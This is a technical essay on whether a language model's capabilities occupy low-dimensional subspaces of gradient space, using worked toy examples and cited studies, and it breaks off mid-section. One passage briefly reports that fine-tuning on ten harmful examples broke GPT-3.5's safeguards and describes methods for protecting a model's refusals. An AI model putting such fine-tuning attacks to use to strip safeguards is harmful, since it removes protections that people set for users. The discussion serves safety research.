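# Do the capabilities of language models occupy low-dimensional subspaces of gradient space?

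## Gradients, subspaces and capabilities

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions depend on numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large model. Some researchers believe that each of a model's abilities, such as arithmetic or translation into French, depends on only a few directions in the space of these numbers. If they are right, an engineer could find the directions behind one ability and then track, protect or delete that ability without changing the rest of the model.

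### Parameters, loss and gradient

The model's adjustable numbers are called its parameters. Most of them are weights, which the model multiplies by other numbers as it turns input into output. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, sees no conceptual difference between setting the parameters and fitting a line through data points. In both cases, one assumes a formula with some free numbers and adjusts them until the formula fits.

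Adjusting the model requires a measure of how bad its predictions are, a single number called the loss. For language models, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 1 in 100 gives a loss of about 4.6.

If every parameter has its own axis, the whole model is one point in parameter space, which has as many dimensions as the model has parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model with 67 million parameters, so their model is a point in a space of 67 million dimensions. They remark that this vector of parameters has no obvious division into parts. This makes capabilities hard to locate, because nothing in the vector marks which numbers are for arithmetic, for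 example.

A model with three parameters, w₁, w₂ and b, is enough to show how training moves the point. Its prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. When all three parameters are 1 and the inputs are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the prediction is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5.

The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. Raising w₁ by a tiny amount raises the prediction by three times that amount, because x₁ is 3, and the loss rises at the same rate because the error is exactly 1. The rate is 2 for w₂ and 1 for b, so the gradient is (3, 2, 1). It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step in the opposite direction. Subtracting 0.01 times the gradient changes the parameters to (0.97, 0.98, 0.99), which lowers the prediction to 5.86 and the loss from 0.50 to 0.37. The computer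 then calculates a new gradient and takes another step.

Training a real model follows the same procedure with more parameters, and each step usually averages the gradients of many examples. A gradient has one entry per parameter, so gradient space has as many dimensions as parameter space. The gradient depends on both the example and the current parameters, so it differs from one question to another and changes after each training step.

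### Fine-tuning

Developers first train a model on a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on much less data for a narrower purpose.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, write the objective as the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the model's probability of answer y given prompt x. This is the ordinary next-token loss, restricted to the answers.

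Reinforcement learning does without the model answer. The model writes its own attempts and something scores them. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on limiting what models can do, describe two common sources of the score, or reward. One is a second model that developers have trained to imitate human preferences; the other is an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. The simplest algorithm of this kind is REINFORCE, and in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) its gradient is the average, over the model's attempts, of

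reward × (gradient of log π(attempt | prompt)).

The second factor is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, except that its sign flips because reinforcement learning raises the reward, while supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss. So reinforcement learning amounts to supervised training on the model's own attempts, each weighted by its reward. If the model tries an addition problem four times, and one attempt earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the update is a quarter of what supervised fine-tuning on the successful attempt would have produced.

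A gradient computed on arithmetic depends on the particular sums, the objective, and the point in parameter space, so arithmetic has no single gradient. Anyone who claims to have found the directions for an ability therefore has to say which gradients they collected.

### Subspaces and projection

A subspace is the set of all vectors produced by scaling and adding a fixed set of directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two independent directions give a plane. A set of independent directions that generates the subspace is called a basis, and the number of directions in it is the subspace's dimension. The arithmetic is easiest when the basis vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

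In the earlier three-parameter model, whose gradient is (3, 2, 1), the vectors u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) form a basis for a plane. Moving along u₁ changes only w₁, while moving along u₂ changes w₂ and b together in a fixed ratio. Like u₂, a direction in parameter space usually combines changes to many parameters, so a subspace is different from a subset of the parameters.

To project the gradient onto the plane, first measure how far it extends along each basis vector by multiplying entry by entry and adding up:

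- along u₁: 3×1 + 2×0 + 1×0 = 3
- along u₂: 3×0 + 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2

The part of the gradient that lies in the plane is 3u₁ + 2u₂ = (3, 1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from the original gradient leaves (0, 0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the plane. People use "projection" both for keeping the first part and for removing it, so it helps to check which one they mean.

The squared length of the gradient is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The part in the plane accounts for 13 of this, or 93%, and the remainder for 1. With the same step size as before (0.01), a step using only the part in the plane lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.38, almost as much as the full step. A step using only the remainder lowers it to 0.49.

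How impressive 93% is depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions it is not very impressive, since a random plane would hold two thirds of the squared length on average. In a model with a billion parameters, a random plane would hold only about two billionths, so finding one that held 93% would be remarkable.

### Singular value decomposition

I chose that plane myself, but researchers need to find one from data, usually with singular value decomposition (SVD).

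SVD takes a matrix whose rows are vectors and finds the direction along which the rows have the most total squared length. Each later direction has the most among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each direction has a singular value, whose square is the rows' total squared length along that direction.

Keep the toy model at (1, 1, 1) and give it two new examples, with inputs (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) and the right answer 3 in both cases. The model predicts 5 each time, the error is 2, and the two gradients form the matrix

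```
5  3  2
3  5  2
```

The first direction is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), with a singular value of about 8.49. The second is (0.71, −0.71, 0), with a singular value of 2. Their squares are 72 and 4, so the first direction accounts for 72/76, or 95%, of the two gradients' total squared length. It represents what the gradients have in common, which is that lowering all three parameters reduces the loss on both examples. The second direction represents the difference between them.

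Researchers usually find a "capability subspace" by collecting gradients on examples of the ability, running SVD and keeping the top few directions. Because two gradients span at most a plane, and each additional gradient adds at most one dimension, a small sample will always look low-dimensional, whatever the model.

### Activations

Weights stay the same while a trained model runs. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each input. In the toy model, w₁ is 1 for every input, while the activation w₁x₁ is 3 when x₁ is 3 and 7 when x₁ is 7. Each layer of a language model multiplies the incoming activations by matrices of weights and passes on new activations. These are typically a few thousand numbers per token, while the whole model has billions of parameters.

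A direction in activation space is a different object from a direction in parameter space, but the literature makes them easy to confuse. In *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients, apply SVD and call the result a capability subspace. They take these gradients with respect to activations (the "keys" and "values" through which later tokens draw on earlier ones), so the subspace lies in activation space. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) claim that capabilities correspond to directions in a low-dimensional subspace of a model's activations. That could be true even if capabilities do not occupy low-dimensional subspaces of the space of parameter gradients.

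A model's activations affect which of its weights matter for a given input. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, if a weight matrix responds only to certain directions of activation, and the input produces nothing along them, those weights have no effect on how the model processes that input. This gives some reason to expect that a model uses only part of its weights for any one task, but no reason to expect that part to be small.

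### Capabilities

Researchers can't observe a model's arithmetic ability directly, so they give it sums and count the right answers. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, treats a capability the way psychologists treat a personality trait, as something to estimate from noisy test scores. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the concept to psychological testing, where it arose for traits that no one can verify directly.

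Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. If scores depend on wording, gradients may too, and a subspace that a researcher attributes to arithmetic may be specific to one style of word problem. It also isn't clear that scores divide neatly into separate abilities. Kearns found that when researchers apply the standard statistical models of human ability to language models, the "abilities" they extract are often proxies for model size.

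Definitions of a capability in the subspace literature vary in strictness. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, define a capability by a dataset of prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer, such as "bonjour" and "adios" as the French for "hello". Under Balasubramanian and colleagues' stricter definition, a model has a capability if its average score across a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. Claims about abilities require the second definition, because the first does not distinguish an ability from the dataset used to define it.

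### The hypothesis and its uses

Fu and colleagues hypothesize that "each capability occupies a low-dimensional subspace in the high-dimensional parameter space." They propose this as an alternative to looking for the neuron or layer responsible for an ability. They argue that a single component often serves several abilities and that an ability often depends on components throughout the model, whereas a direction in parameter space can involve many components. Their evidence comes from training small edits that lower a model's score on one task, though they concede that these edits need not be the unique or minimal representation of the ability.

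A trained model is a single point in parameter space, so the statement that a capability "occupies" a low-dimensional subspace is naturally read as a claim about changes to the parameters. On this reading, moving the parameters within the subspace changes the capability, and moving them at right angles to it leaves the capability more or less unchanged. The statement still combines five claims, which can be true or false independently.

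Researchers have proposed several uses for such subspaces. The most ambitious is removing a dangerous ability, such as knowing how to make a pathogen more lethal. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training mostly suppresses such abilities, so an attacker can restore them with further fine-tuning. If the hypothesis held, deleting the right directions would remove the ability. A second use is protecting a model's refusals while customers fine-tune it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5, and they propose removing the part of each update that conflicts with a "safety subspace". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead protects general ability from safety training, using gradients from small reasoning, coding and truthfulness datasets. Hao and colleagues want to select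 the training signal for one ability. They use their subspace to filter a model's activations while it generates its own training data, hoping that the data will carry the skill without quirks of style. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use directions in parameter space to track how abilities form. They split each example's change in loss into contributions from separate directions. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the examples by those contributions revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which grouping them by their ordinary loss curves did not.

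## What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis consists of five claims: concentration, sufficiency, necessity, distinctness and stability. Each needs an exact definition because evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the others.

### The five claims

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, D their number, g₁ to g_N the gradients on N examples of the capability, S a k-dimensional subspace, and Pg the part of a gradient g that lies in S.

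Concentration means that S holds most of the squared length of the gradients:

(|Pg₁|² + … + |Pg_N|²) / (|g₁|² + … + |g_N|²) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.1, S holds at least 90%. This is meaningful only if k is much smaller than N and D, and the examples were not used to find S.

Sufficiency means that a model can gain the capability through parameter updates that stay inside S. Each training step uses Pg in place of g, so θ becomes θ − ηPg, where η is the step size. The final score must come close to that of unrestricted training.

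The subspace S can be necessary for learning a capability or for keeping it. S is necessary for learning if training fails to produce the capability when every step leaves out the part of the gradient in S, so that θ becomes θ − η(g − Pg). S is necessary for keeping the capability if undoing the change inside S lowers the model's score to that of a reference model θ₀ that lacks the capability, such as the same model before fine-tuning. Undoing that change gives θ − P(θ − θ₀). S can meet the second condition without meeting the first, because undoing the change may remove a capability that further training then restores through other directions.

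S is distinct if moving θ within it changes the score on this capability and leaves the scores on others roughly unchanged. For gradients, this means that S contains no larger a fraction of the squared length of another capability's gradient than a random k-dimensional subspace would, which is k/D on average.

Stability means that researchers find nearly the same subspace when they change the dataset, prompt format or checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at some stage of training). They measure this with an overlap score that runs from 0, when the subspaces are at right angles, to 1, when one contains the other.

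### How the claims come apart

Suppose a model has two parameters, starts at (0, 0), and answers correctly only when both parameters are close to 1. Its loss on every example is ½[100(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²]. The gradient at the start is (−100, −1) for every example, so all the gradients lie on one line and concentration is perfect. Training along that line ends near (1, 0.01). The loss has dropped by 99%, from 50.5 to 0.49, but the model still can't do the task, so sufficiency fails. Stability fails too, because the gradient at the new point is almost entirely along w₂, at right angles to the original line. In a language model, the steep direction might control the format of the answer and the shallow one its correctness.

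In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) found something similar in real networks. They trained a small network on several tasks, trained it further on one task until it got worse at another, and then retrained it briefly on the full mixture. They did the same with small add-ons to two early language models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2. At any one checkpoint, a task's gradients lay mostly in a few directions. But the subspace measured at the start of retraining contained only a modest part of the weight change that restored the lost task, and the subspace measured before the forgetting contained almost none of it. The useful directions drifted substantially within 100 steps. In models with around a billion parameters, they had trouble distinguishing low dimension from sampling noise, so the evidence is strongest for small models.

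Sufficiency doesn't require concentration. Suppose each example's gradient is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and a vector of length 10 in its own random direction. The shared direction accounts for only 1/101 of the squared length. But over 10,000 examples, the random parts average to a vector of length about 0.1, so a training step along the shared direction does nearly everything a full step does. A second sample of 10,000 examples would give nearly the same direction, so stability holds too.

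A subspace can also be sufficient without being necessary. If a model's prediction is (w₁ + w₂)x and the right answer is x, training either w₁ or w₂ alone solves the problem, so blocking just one of them doesn't prevent learning. Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, found this kind of redundancy in two-layer networks learning modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around after 96). Such networks first memorize the training problems, then suddenly start solving new ones, often much later. Xu restricted updates of the attention weights, which control how information moves between positions in the input, to three dominant directions. This brought the jump forward by a factor of about 2.3, but restricting updates to three random directions worked just as well, and blocking the dominant directions didn't prevent the jump.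 Because Xu restricted only the attention weights and computed the dominant directions from a sliding window of recent training, the result doesn't show that one fixed subspace is sufficient for the whole model.

Now suppose that arithmetic depends on the product w₁w₃ and translation on w₂w₃. Setting w₃ to zero destroys both, so the w₃ direction is necessary for arithmetic but not specific to it. It isn't sufficient either, because no value of w₃ produces arithmetic while w₁ is zero. Any parameters a model needs to process its prompt would behave like w₃.

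Finally, a model could use w₁ for sums in digits, w₂ for sums in words and w₃ for translation. Both kinds of arithmetic are distinct from translation, but a subspace found with "7 + 5" has zero overlap with one found with "seven plus five". A researcher could call the plane spanned by w₁ and w₂ the arithmetic subspace. This works for two formats, but if every new format adds another dimension, the subspace will soon stop being low-dimensional.

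### What each use requires

Removing a dangerous ability requires necessity, because otherwise the ability survives or comes back. It also requires distinctness, to avoid damaging other abilities. If attackers can fine-tune the model, the relevant form of necessity is the learning version. Sufficiency doesn't help, because deleting w₁ in the redundant model above leaves w₂, which can replace it.

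Monitoring an ability requires its directions to stay stable during training. If they drift, a developer who tracks the ability along directions from an early checkpoint will see the signal fall even when the ability is intact. The signal also has to be distinct to that ability, or it may rise because of something else.

To protect an ability during further training, engineers need its gradients to be concentrated in a few directions, so that blocking those directions prevents most of the damage. The directions can be less stable if engineers keep remeasuring them. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a method that recomputes the protected subspace at regular intervals because the local geometry can shift during training. Enough of the gradient from the new training must also lie outside the blocked directions, or the model will learn nothing.

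A training signal selected for a single ability must be sufficient to teach that ability and distinct enough to teach little else.

### Versions that are trivially true

Some versions of the hypothesis hold for any model and any data. The average gradient on any set of examples, whether arithmetic questions or shopping lists, is one vector, and N gradients span at most N dimensions. The total weight change from training is also a single vector, so a researcher who knows the final weights can reach them by moving along a straight line from the starting weights. One dimension is therefore enough for every capability if the researcher may choose it after training.

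The "general-capability subspace" in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* is the span of a handful of gradients, one from each small reference dataset, so it can't have more dimensions than there are datasets. That is fine for a method that aims to protect performance on those datasets, but the subspace's small size is not evidence that general capability is low-dimensional.

The hypothesis is a substantial claim only if it covers many examples, formats and checkpoints. In a model with a billion parameters, 200 gradients of equal length in random directions would be almost exactly at right angles to one another, and capturing 90% of their total squared length would take about 180 directions. For 2,000 gradients it would take about 1,800. It would be a real discovery if 15 directions captured that share for 200 arithmetic examples and about 15 still did for 2,000, including new formats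 and later checkpoints.

### Gradients, weight changes and activations

A gradient is computed at one point in parameter space, while fine-tuning passes through many. In *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) show that after one epoch (one pass through the data) of plain gradient descent, the total weight change is the gradient multiplied by minus the learning rate, so the two lie along the same line. This is little more than the update rule, since plain gradient descent takes one step per epoch. *Model Merging* (2026) gives an approximate version for several epochs, with an error on the order of the learning rate squared. In its experiments on image tasks, the gradient of the first epoch dominated the fine-tuning run in both size and direction.

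That doesn't always happen. In the two-parameter model above, the first step runs along (100, 1), while the total change that solves the task runs along (1, 1), 44 degrees away.

The total change also depends on the training objective. For *Capability Vectors*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, AlexWortega fine-tuned the attention weights of a 4-billion-parameter language model on the same maths data with different losses. Supervised fine-tuning and two other losses gave weight changes with cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 between them (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, gave a change nearly at right angles to those, with a cosine of at most 0.13. These results come from a model's description page, not a peer-reviewed paper, and changes at right angles could still share a subspace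 of a few dimensions. But the weight change from one run is not a unique "maths direction", since a different loss can give a different one.

Activations are a third kind of object, but their derivatives with respect to the weights let one calculate how a small change to the weights shifts them. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko took one gradient step on a model with half a billion parameters and compared the resulting shift in activations with a steering vector, a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They had built the steering vector separately, from the difference between the activations for true and false statements. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.58, where one would expect a value near 0 for random directions. They call these results preliminary.

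Low-dimensional structure in activations can therefore show up in the weights, but the two spaces are not interchangeable. For instance, Balasubramanian and colleagues claim that a linear map can transfer a capability's direction in activation space between models of different sizes. There is no obvious equivalent in parameter space, because the models have different parameters. The subspace that Hao and colleagues describe also lies in activation space, so its dimension doesn't directly show how many directions in weight space an ability needs.

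### Dependence on coordinates

Whether a set of gradients looks low-dimensional depends on the units of the parameters. In the two-parameter model, the gradient at the start is (−100, −1), and the first axis accounts for 99.99% of its squared length. If the model stores v = 100w₁ instead of w₁, its predictions stay the same. But its loss changes a hundred times more slowly with v than with w₁, so the gradient becomes (−1, −1) and the first axis accounts for half of the squared length.

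The same trick works on a real language model. In some places, activations pass through two weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Multiplying the first matrix by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but makes the first matrix's gradient ten times smaller and the second's ten times larger. Two models that give the same outputs on every prompt can therefore differ in which directions dominate their gradients.

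Gradients that lie exactly in a k-dimensional subspace would still do so after any such rescaling. But real gradients have only most of their squared length in a subspace, and rescaling changes that fraction. Rescaling also changes which directions are at right angles, so deleting the part of a weight change that lies in S is a different edit in different coordinates. One solution is to measure a direction by how much it changes the model's output probabilities instead of by its length in parameter space.

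Optimizers routinely rescale gradients. Adam, a standard choice for language models, divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's usual size. In the two-parameter model, its first step moves both parameters by the same amount, along (1, 1), which leads straight to the solution. So the direction of Adam's step gives a sufficient line in this model, but the raw gradient does not.

Xu compared the two approaches on the networks learning modular arithmetic, trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step. Xu took one set of directions from SVD of recent weight updates and another from SVD of recent gradients. Xu then nudged the weights along each direction and measured the change in the model's sensitivity to its input, relative to a nudge in a random direction. For addition, the effect peaked at about 9 times the random effect for update directions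 and about 200 times for gradient directions. In a network learning four operations at once, update directions did no better than random ones, while directions from each operation's own gradients reached 20 to 45 times the random effect.

This is good evidence that the two procedures find different directions, but weaker evidence that the gradient finds the right ones. As Xu acknowledges, the measure favours gradients almost by construction, because both are computed from the same derivatives. In the four-operation network, the optimizer also isn't the only difference, because the network's updates combine the gradients of all four operations.

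### What counts as one capability

All five claims presuppose a definition of the capability. For example, to answer a question from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems, a model has to follow a short story, choose the operations, carry them out and present the result. A subspace found with GSM8K may belong to any of these steps. A good score also doesn't imply skill at arithmetic in general. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, point out that models that do well on hard reasoning tests can remain unreliable at counting. Before calling the subspace arithmetic, a researcher would want to check whether it also contains the gradients of bare sums, and whether it contains those of stories that involve no calculation.

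It is also hard to say whether multiplication in English and multiplication in French are one capability or two. One could count them as one if training in one language improves performance in the other. *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (2024) takes this approach to linguistic tasks. It fine-tunes a model on one task and measures the effect on the others, and it also measures how well the tasks' gradients align. This bases the division on evidence instead of taste. But if "the same capability" just means "tasks whose gradients align", concentration and distinctness become true by definition. The tasks therefore have to be grouped by a criterion independent of the gradients, such as whether training on one task improves scores on another.

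An ability that a model has but doesn't show is an even harder case. In *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, Luan, Xu and Xu (2026) edited Llama 3.1 8B without any training. They evened out the singular values of the matrices in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The model's score on GSM8K questions, answered without written reasoning, rose from 32% to 55%. The rate of format errors was zero before and after the edit, so better formatting doesn't explain the gain.

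The model may have been able to solve those extra problems before the edit, but the edit may equally have created part of the ability, since it altered every feed-forward layer and 55% was the best result among nine settings. The answer depends on how we define a capability. The edit added capability if we mean the model's score under a fixed prompt, whereas the original score understated the capability if we mean what the model can do after a small adjustment. The distinction matters for removal because an edit that lowers a score may only have hidden the ability.

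Judging whether a capability is distinct also requires a list of other capabilities to compare it with, and researchers use very different lists. Fu and colleagues checked their edits against 24 tasks, using questions that a language model wrote and people filtered. Luan and colleagues had a language model divide each of 118 test topics among seven capabilities, then kept only three: factual knowledge, language understanding and deductive reasoning. Those three accounted for only 26% of the variation in how scores changed after the edits.

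Fang and colleagues drew 14 domains and 91 subskills from textbooks and research on human cognition. The domains don't include arithmetic or translation, which the subspace literature often uses as examples of capabilities. The domains overlap by design. Of the 3,388 papers classified as directly studying reasoning, 1,864 are also classified as directly studying the understanding of meaning. When two cognitive scientists independently sorted 50 papers by domain, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Fang and colleagues don't claim that the domains correspond to anything inside a model, so there is no reason to expect 14 separate subspaces.

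Statistical analysis of benchmark scores produces a far shorter list. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) looked for factors, hidden variables that would explain why the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks rise and fall together. Zhu kept one factor, using a rule fixed in advance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. But as Zhu notes, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in an earlier set of models, and Maimon and colleagues found eight using a different rule for how many to keep.

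The answer can change even within one dataset. When Zhu extracted three factors instead of the number the rule gave, the four benchmarks of economically useful work grouped together on one of them. Three factors also predicted a withheld benchmark better than a single average did with linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

Even if researchers agreed on the number of factors, they couldn't infer from it how many subspaces a model contains, because these analyses compare models with one another. Newer or larger models tend to be better at everything, and Kearns links the dominant factor to model size while Zhu links it to release date. Just as arm length and leg length are correlated across people though arms and legs are separate limbs, arithmetic and translation could improve together from one model to the next while depending on entirely different directions within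 each model.

The choice of which capabilities to list can determine whether their subspaces count as distinct, even before any gradients are computed. A single general capability has no others to be compared with, while some subspaces should overlap if the list contains 91 overlapping subskills. A claim about "the arithmetic subspace" therefore has to specify which problems, wordings and languages count as arithmetic, and which other tasks the subspace is not supposed to affect.

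## Whether gradients concentrate in a few directions

Concentration is the easiest of the five claims to test, since the test requires only a set of gradients and a singular value decomposition. But small samples and short texts make gradients look low-dimensional in any model. Even when gradients do concentrate, the directions that hold most of the gradient may contribute almost nothing to learning.

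### Measuring concentration and overlap

If σ₁ to σ_N are the singular values of a set of N gradients, from largest to smallest, the share of the top k directions is

(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_N²)

where the denominator is the total squared length of all the gradients.

For a large model, the matrix of gradients is too big to decompose directly, but its singular values depend only on the N × N table of inner products between the gradients. The squared singular values are the table's eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales vectors whose direction it doesn't change. For the toy gradients (5, 3, 2) and (3, 5, 2), the inner product is 38 for each gradient with itself and 34 between the two. The eigenvalues are 38 + 34 = 72 and 38 − 34 = 4, the same values as before. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of fine-tuning in speech language models, uses this shortcut with one gradient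 per dialect.

The effective dimension is the smallest k whose share reaches a chosen threshold. In the toy example, the top direction holds 94.7%, so the effective dimension is 1 at a threshold of 90% and 2 at a threshold of 95%. Some researchers avoid the threshold by using entropy, which measures how evenly the singular values are spread. *MI-Distillation* (2026) uses entropy to compare a model's gradients from short and long written reasoning. Researchers usually divide the singular values by their sum, compute the entropy and take its exponential. The result is n when n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and about 1.6 in the toy example. The same two gradients therefore have 1, about 1.6 or 2 dimensions, depending on the definition.

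To compare two subspaces of a d-dimensional space, put an orthonormal basis of each (vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another) into the columns of two matrices, A and B. If the subspaces have k₁ and k₂ dimensions, their overlap is

‖AᵀB‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖AᵀB‖² is the sum of the squared inner products between every column of A and every column of B. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5.

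Random subspaces also overlap. In a d-dimensional space, a random unit vector has, on average, k/d of its squared length in any given k-dimensional subspace. For two subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂, averaging over the basis vectors of the smaller one gives a random baseline of max(k₁, k₂)/d. When d is 4,096, the baseline is 0.0024 for two 10-dimensional subspaces and 0.24 for two 1,000-dimensional ones. An overlap of 0.24 between two 1,000-dimensional subspaces is therefore about what is expected by chance, though it would be 100 times the baseline for two 10-dimensional ones.

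### Sample size and text length

As the earlier example of 200 random gradients showed, N unrelated gradients of equal length need about 0.9N directions to capture 90% of their total squared length. Ten such gradients will therefore look nine-dimensional, whether they come from ten arithmetic problems or ten sentences from different novels.

Unequal lengths can make the number smaller still. If one of the ten gradients is ten times as long as the others, its squared length is 100 against 9 for the rest combined, and a single direction holds 92% of the total. This can easily happen because an example the model gets badly wrong usually has a much larger gradient than one it gets right. Scaling every gradient to length 1 fixes this but leaves the effect of sample size. To detect that effect, researchers can add examples and see whether the effective dimension levels off. They can also find the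 directions using half of the examples and measure the share of the other half's squared length that lies in them, which would be close to zero if the gradients were unrelated.

The number of tokens causes a separate problem inside each weight matrix. Suppose a layer multiplies the activations x_t at each token position t by a weight matrix W. Let e_t be the error vector at that position, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The gradient for W is then

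G = e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ

Each term is a table of products, with one row for each entry of e_t and one column for each entry of x_t. For e = (3, −1) and x = (1, 2), it is

```
 3   6
−1  −2
```

The second row is a multiple of the first, so this table has rank 1. A sum of T such tables, one per token, has rank at most T. Any 20-token text, whether an arithmetic question or a shopping list, therefore gives a gradient of rank at most 20 in a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, under 0.5% of the maximum.

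Most of the gradient usually lies in even fewer directions than that, because the activations at different positions resemble one another. Every row of G is a combination of the input vectors, so G cannot contain input directions that the text doesn't produce. *AGZO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models without computing gradients, reports that the singular values of both the gradients and the input activations fall off quickly, and that the activations almost entirely determine the subspace in which a layer's gradient lies. This kind of low rank comes from the input text, regardless of what the model is supposed to learn from it.

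*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measures how many components it takes to reproduce the logit gradient in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. This is the gradient with respect to the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token. Fewer than 1,000 components reproduce 70% of it. Reproducing 99.9% takes more components as the batch grows, up to 30,000 for 500,000 tokens. Although these gradients are with respect to outputs rather than weights, they show that one gradient can look narrow or broad depending on the error one tolerates and the number of tokens.

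The rank of one gradient matrix also does not determine how many dimensions a set of gradients spans. The four 2 × 2 matrices with a single 1 and three 0s each have rank 1, but together they span all four dimensions of the space of 2 × 2 matrices. Conversely, the nonzero multiples of the identity matrix all have full rank but lie on a single line. So the gradient of every arithmetic example could have low rank even if the gradients together spanned thousands of dimensions.

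### The steepest directions of the loss

The best-known evidence that gradients concentrate in a few directions comes from image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed number of classes. It relies on the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the loss with one row and one column per parameter. Each entry in the table is the rate at which one entry of the gradient changes as one parameter increases.

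A step along an eigenvector of the Hessian changes the gradient only along that direction, and the eigenvalue is the rate of that change. Where the eigenvalue is large, the loss curves sharply along its eigenvector. For the earlier loss ½[100(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²], the eigenvectors lie along the two axes, with eigenvalues of 100 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. The loss forms a valley with steep walls in the w₁ direction and a floor that slopes gently along w₂.

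Sagun and colleagues had already found that classifiers have a few large Hessian eigenvalues, roughly one per class, and a great many near zero. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured how much of the gradient lies along those top eigenvectors. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and two convolutional networks on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). Both datasets have ten classes. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, but measured the gradient on the whole training set.

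The share of the gradient's squared length in the top ten directions started small and quickly rose to nearly 100%. The MNIST network has about 90,000 parameters, so ten random directions would hold about 0.01%. The subspace spanned by the top ten directions was also fairly stable. After the first hundred steps or so, it overlapped substantially with the corresponding subspace much later in training, even though individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The next ten eigenvectors were not stable in this way.

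Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that "learning may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace." They reasoned that if nearly all of the gradient lies in the subspace, a step using only that part should lower the loss almost as much as a full step. They noted that this reasoning holds only if the loss is close to linear over the length of a step.

One of their controls also makes it doubtful that the concentration reflects an ability. For a wider range of networks, they used a test that takes less compute, the cosine between the gradient and the Hessian-gradient product, which is high when the gradient lies in the top directions. The average cosine was between 0.86 and 0.99 in every setting they listed, including 0.86 for networks trained on random labels, which follow no rule, so the network can only memorize them.

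It is unclear what the result would predict for language models. A classifier with ten classes has about ten dominant directions, but a language model chooses its next token from tens of thousands. If the number of dominant directions scaled with the number of possible outputs, the subspace would not be as small as the capability hypothesis requires.

### Large gradients without progress

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested whether the few dominant directions that contain most of the gradient are enough for training. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR10 photographs, and a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) on 1,000 movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They waited until the part of the gradient in the dominant directions had at least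 95% of the full gradient's length, or about 90% of its squared length. They then continued training in two separate runs, using only the dominant part of each update in one and only the remainder, which they call the bulk, in the other. They recomputed the dominant directions at every step, so a drifting subspace can't explain the results.

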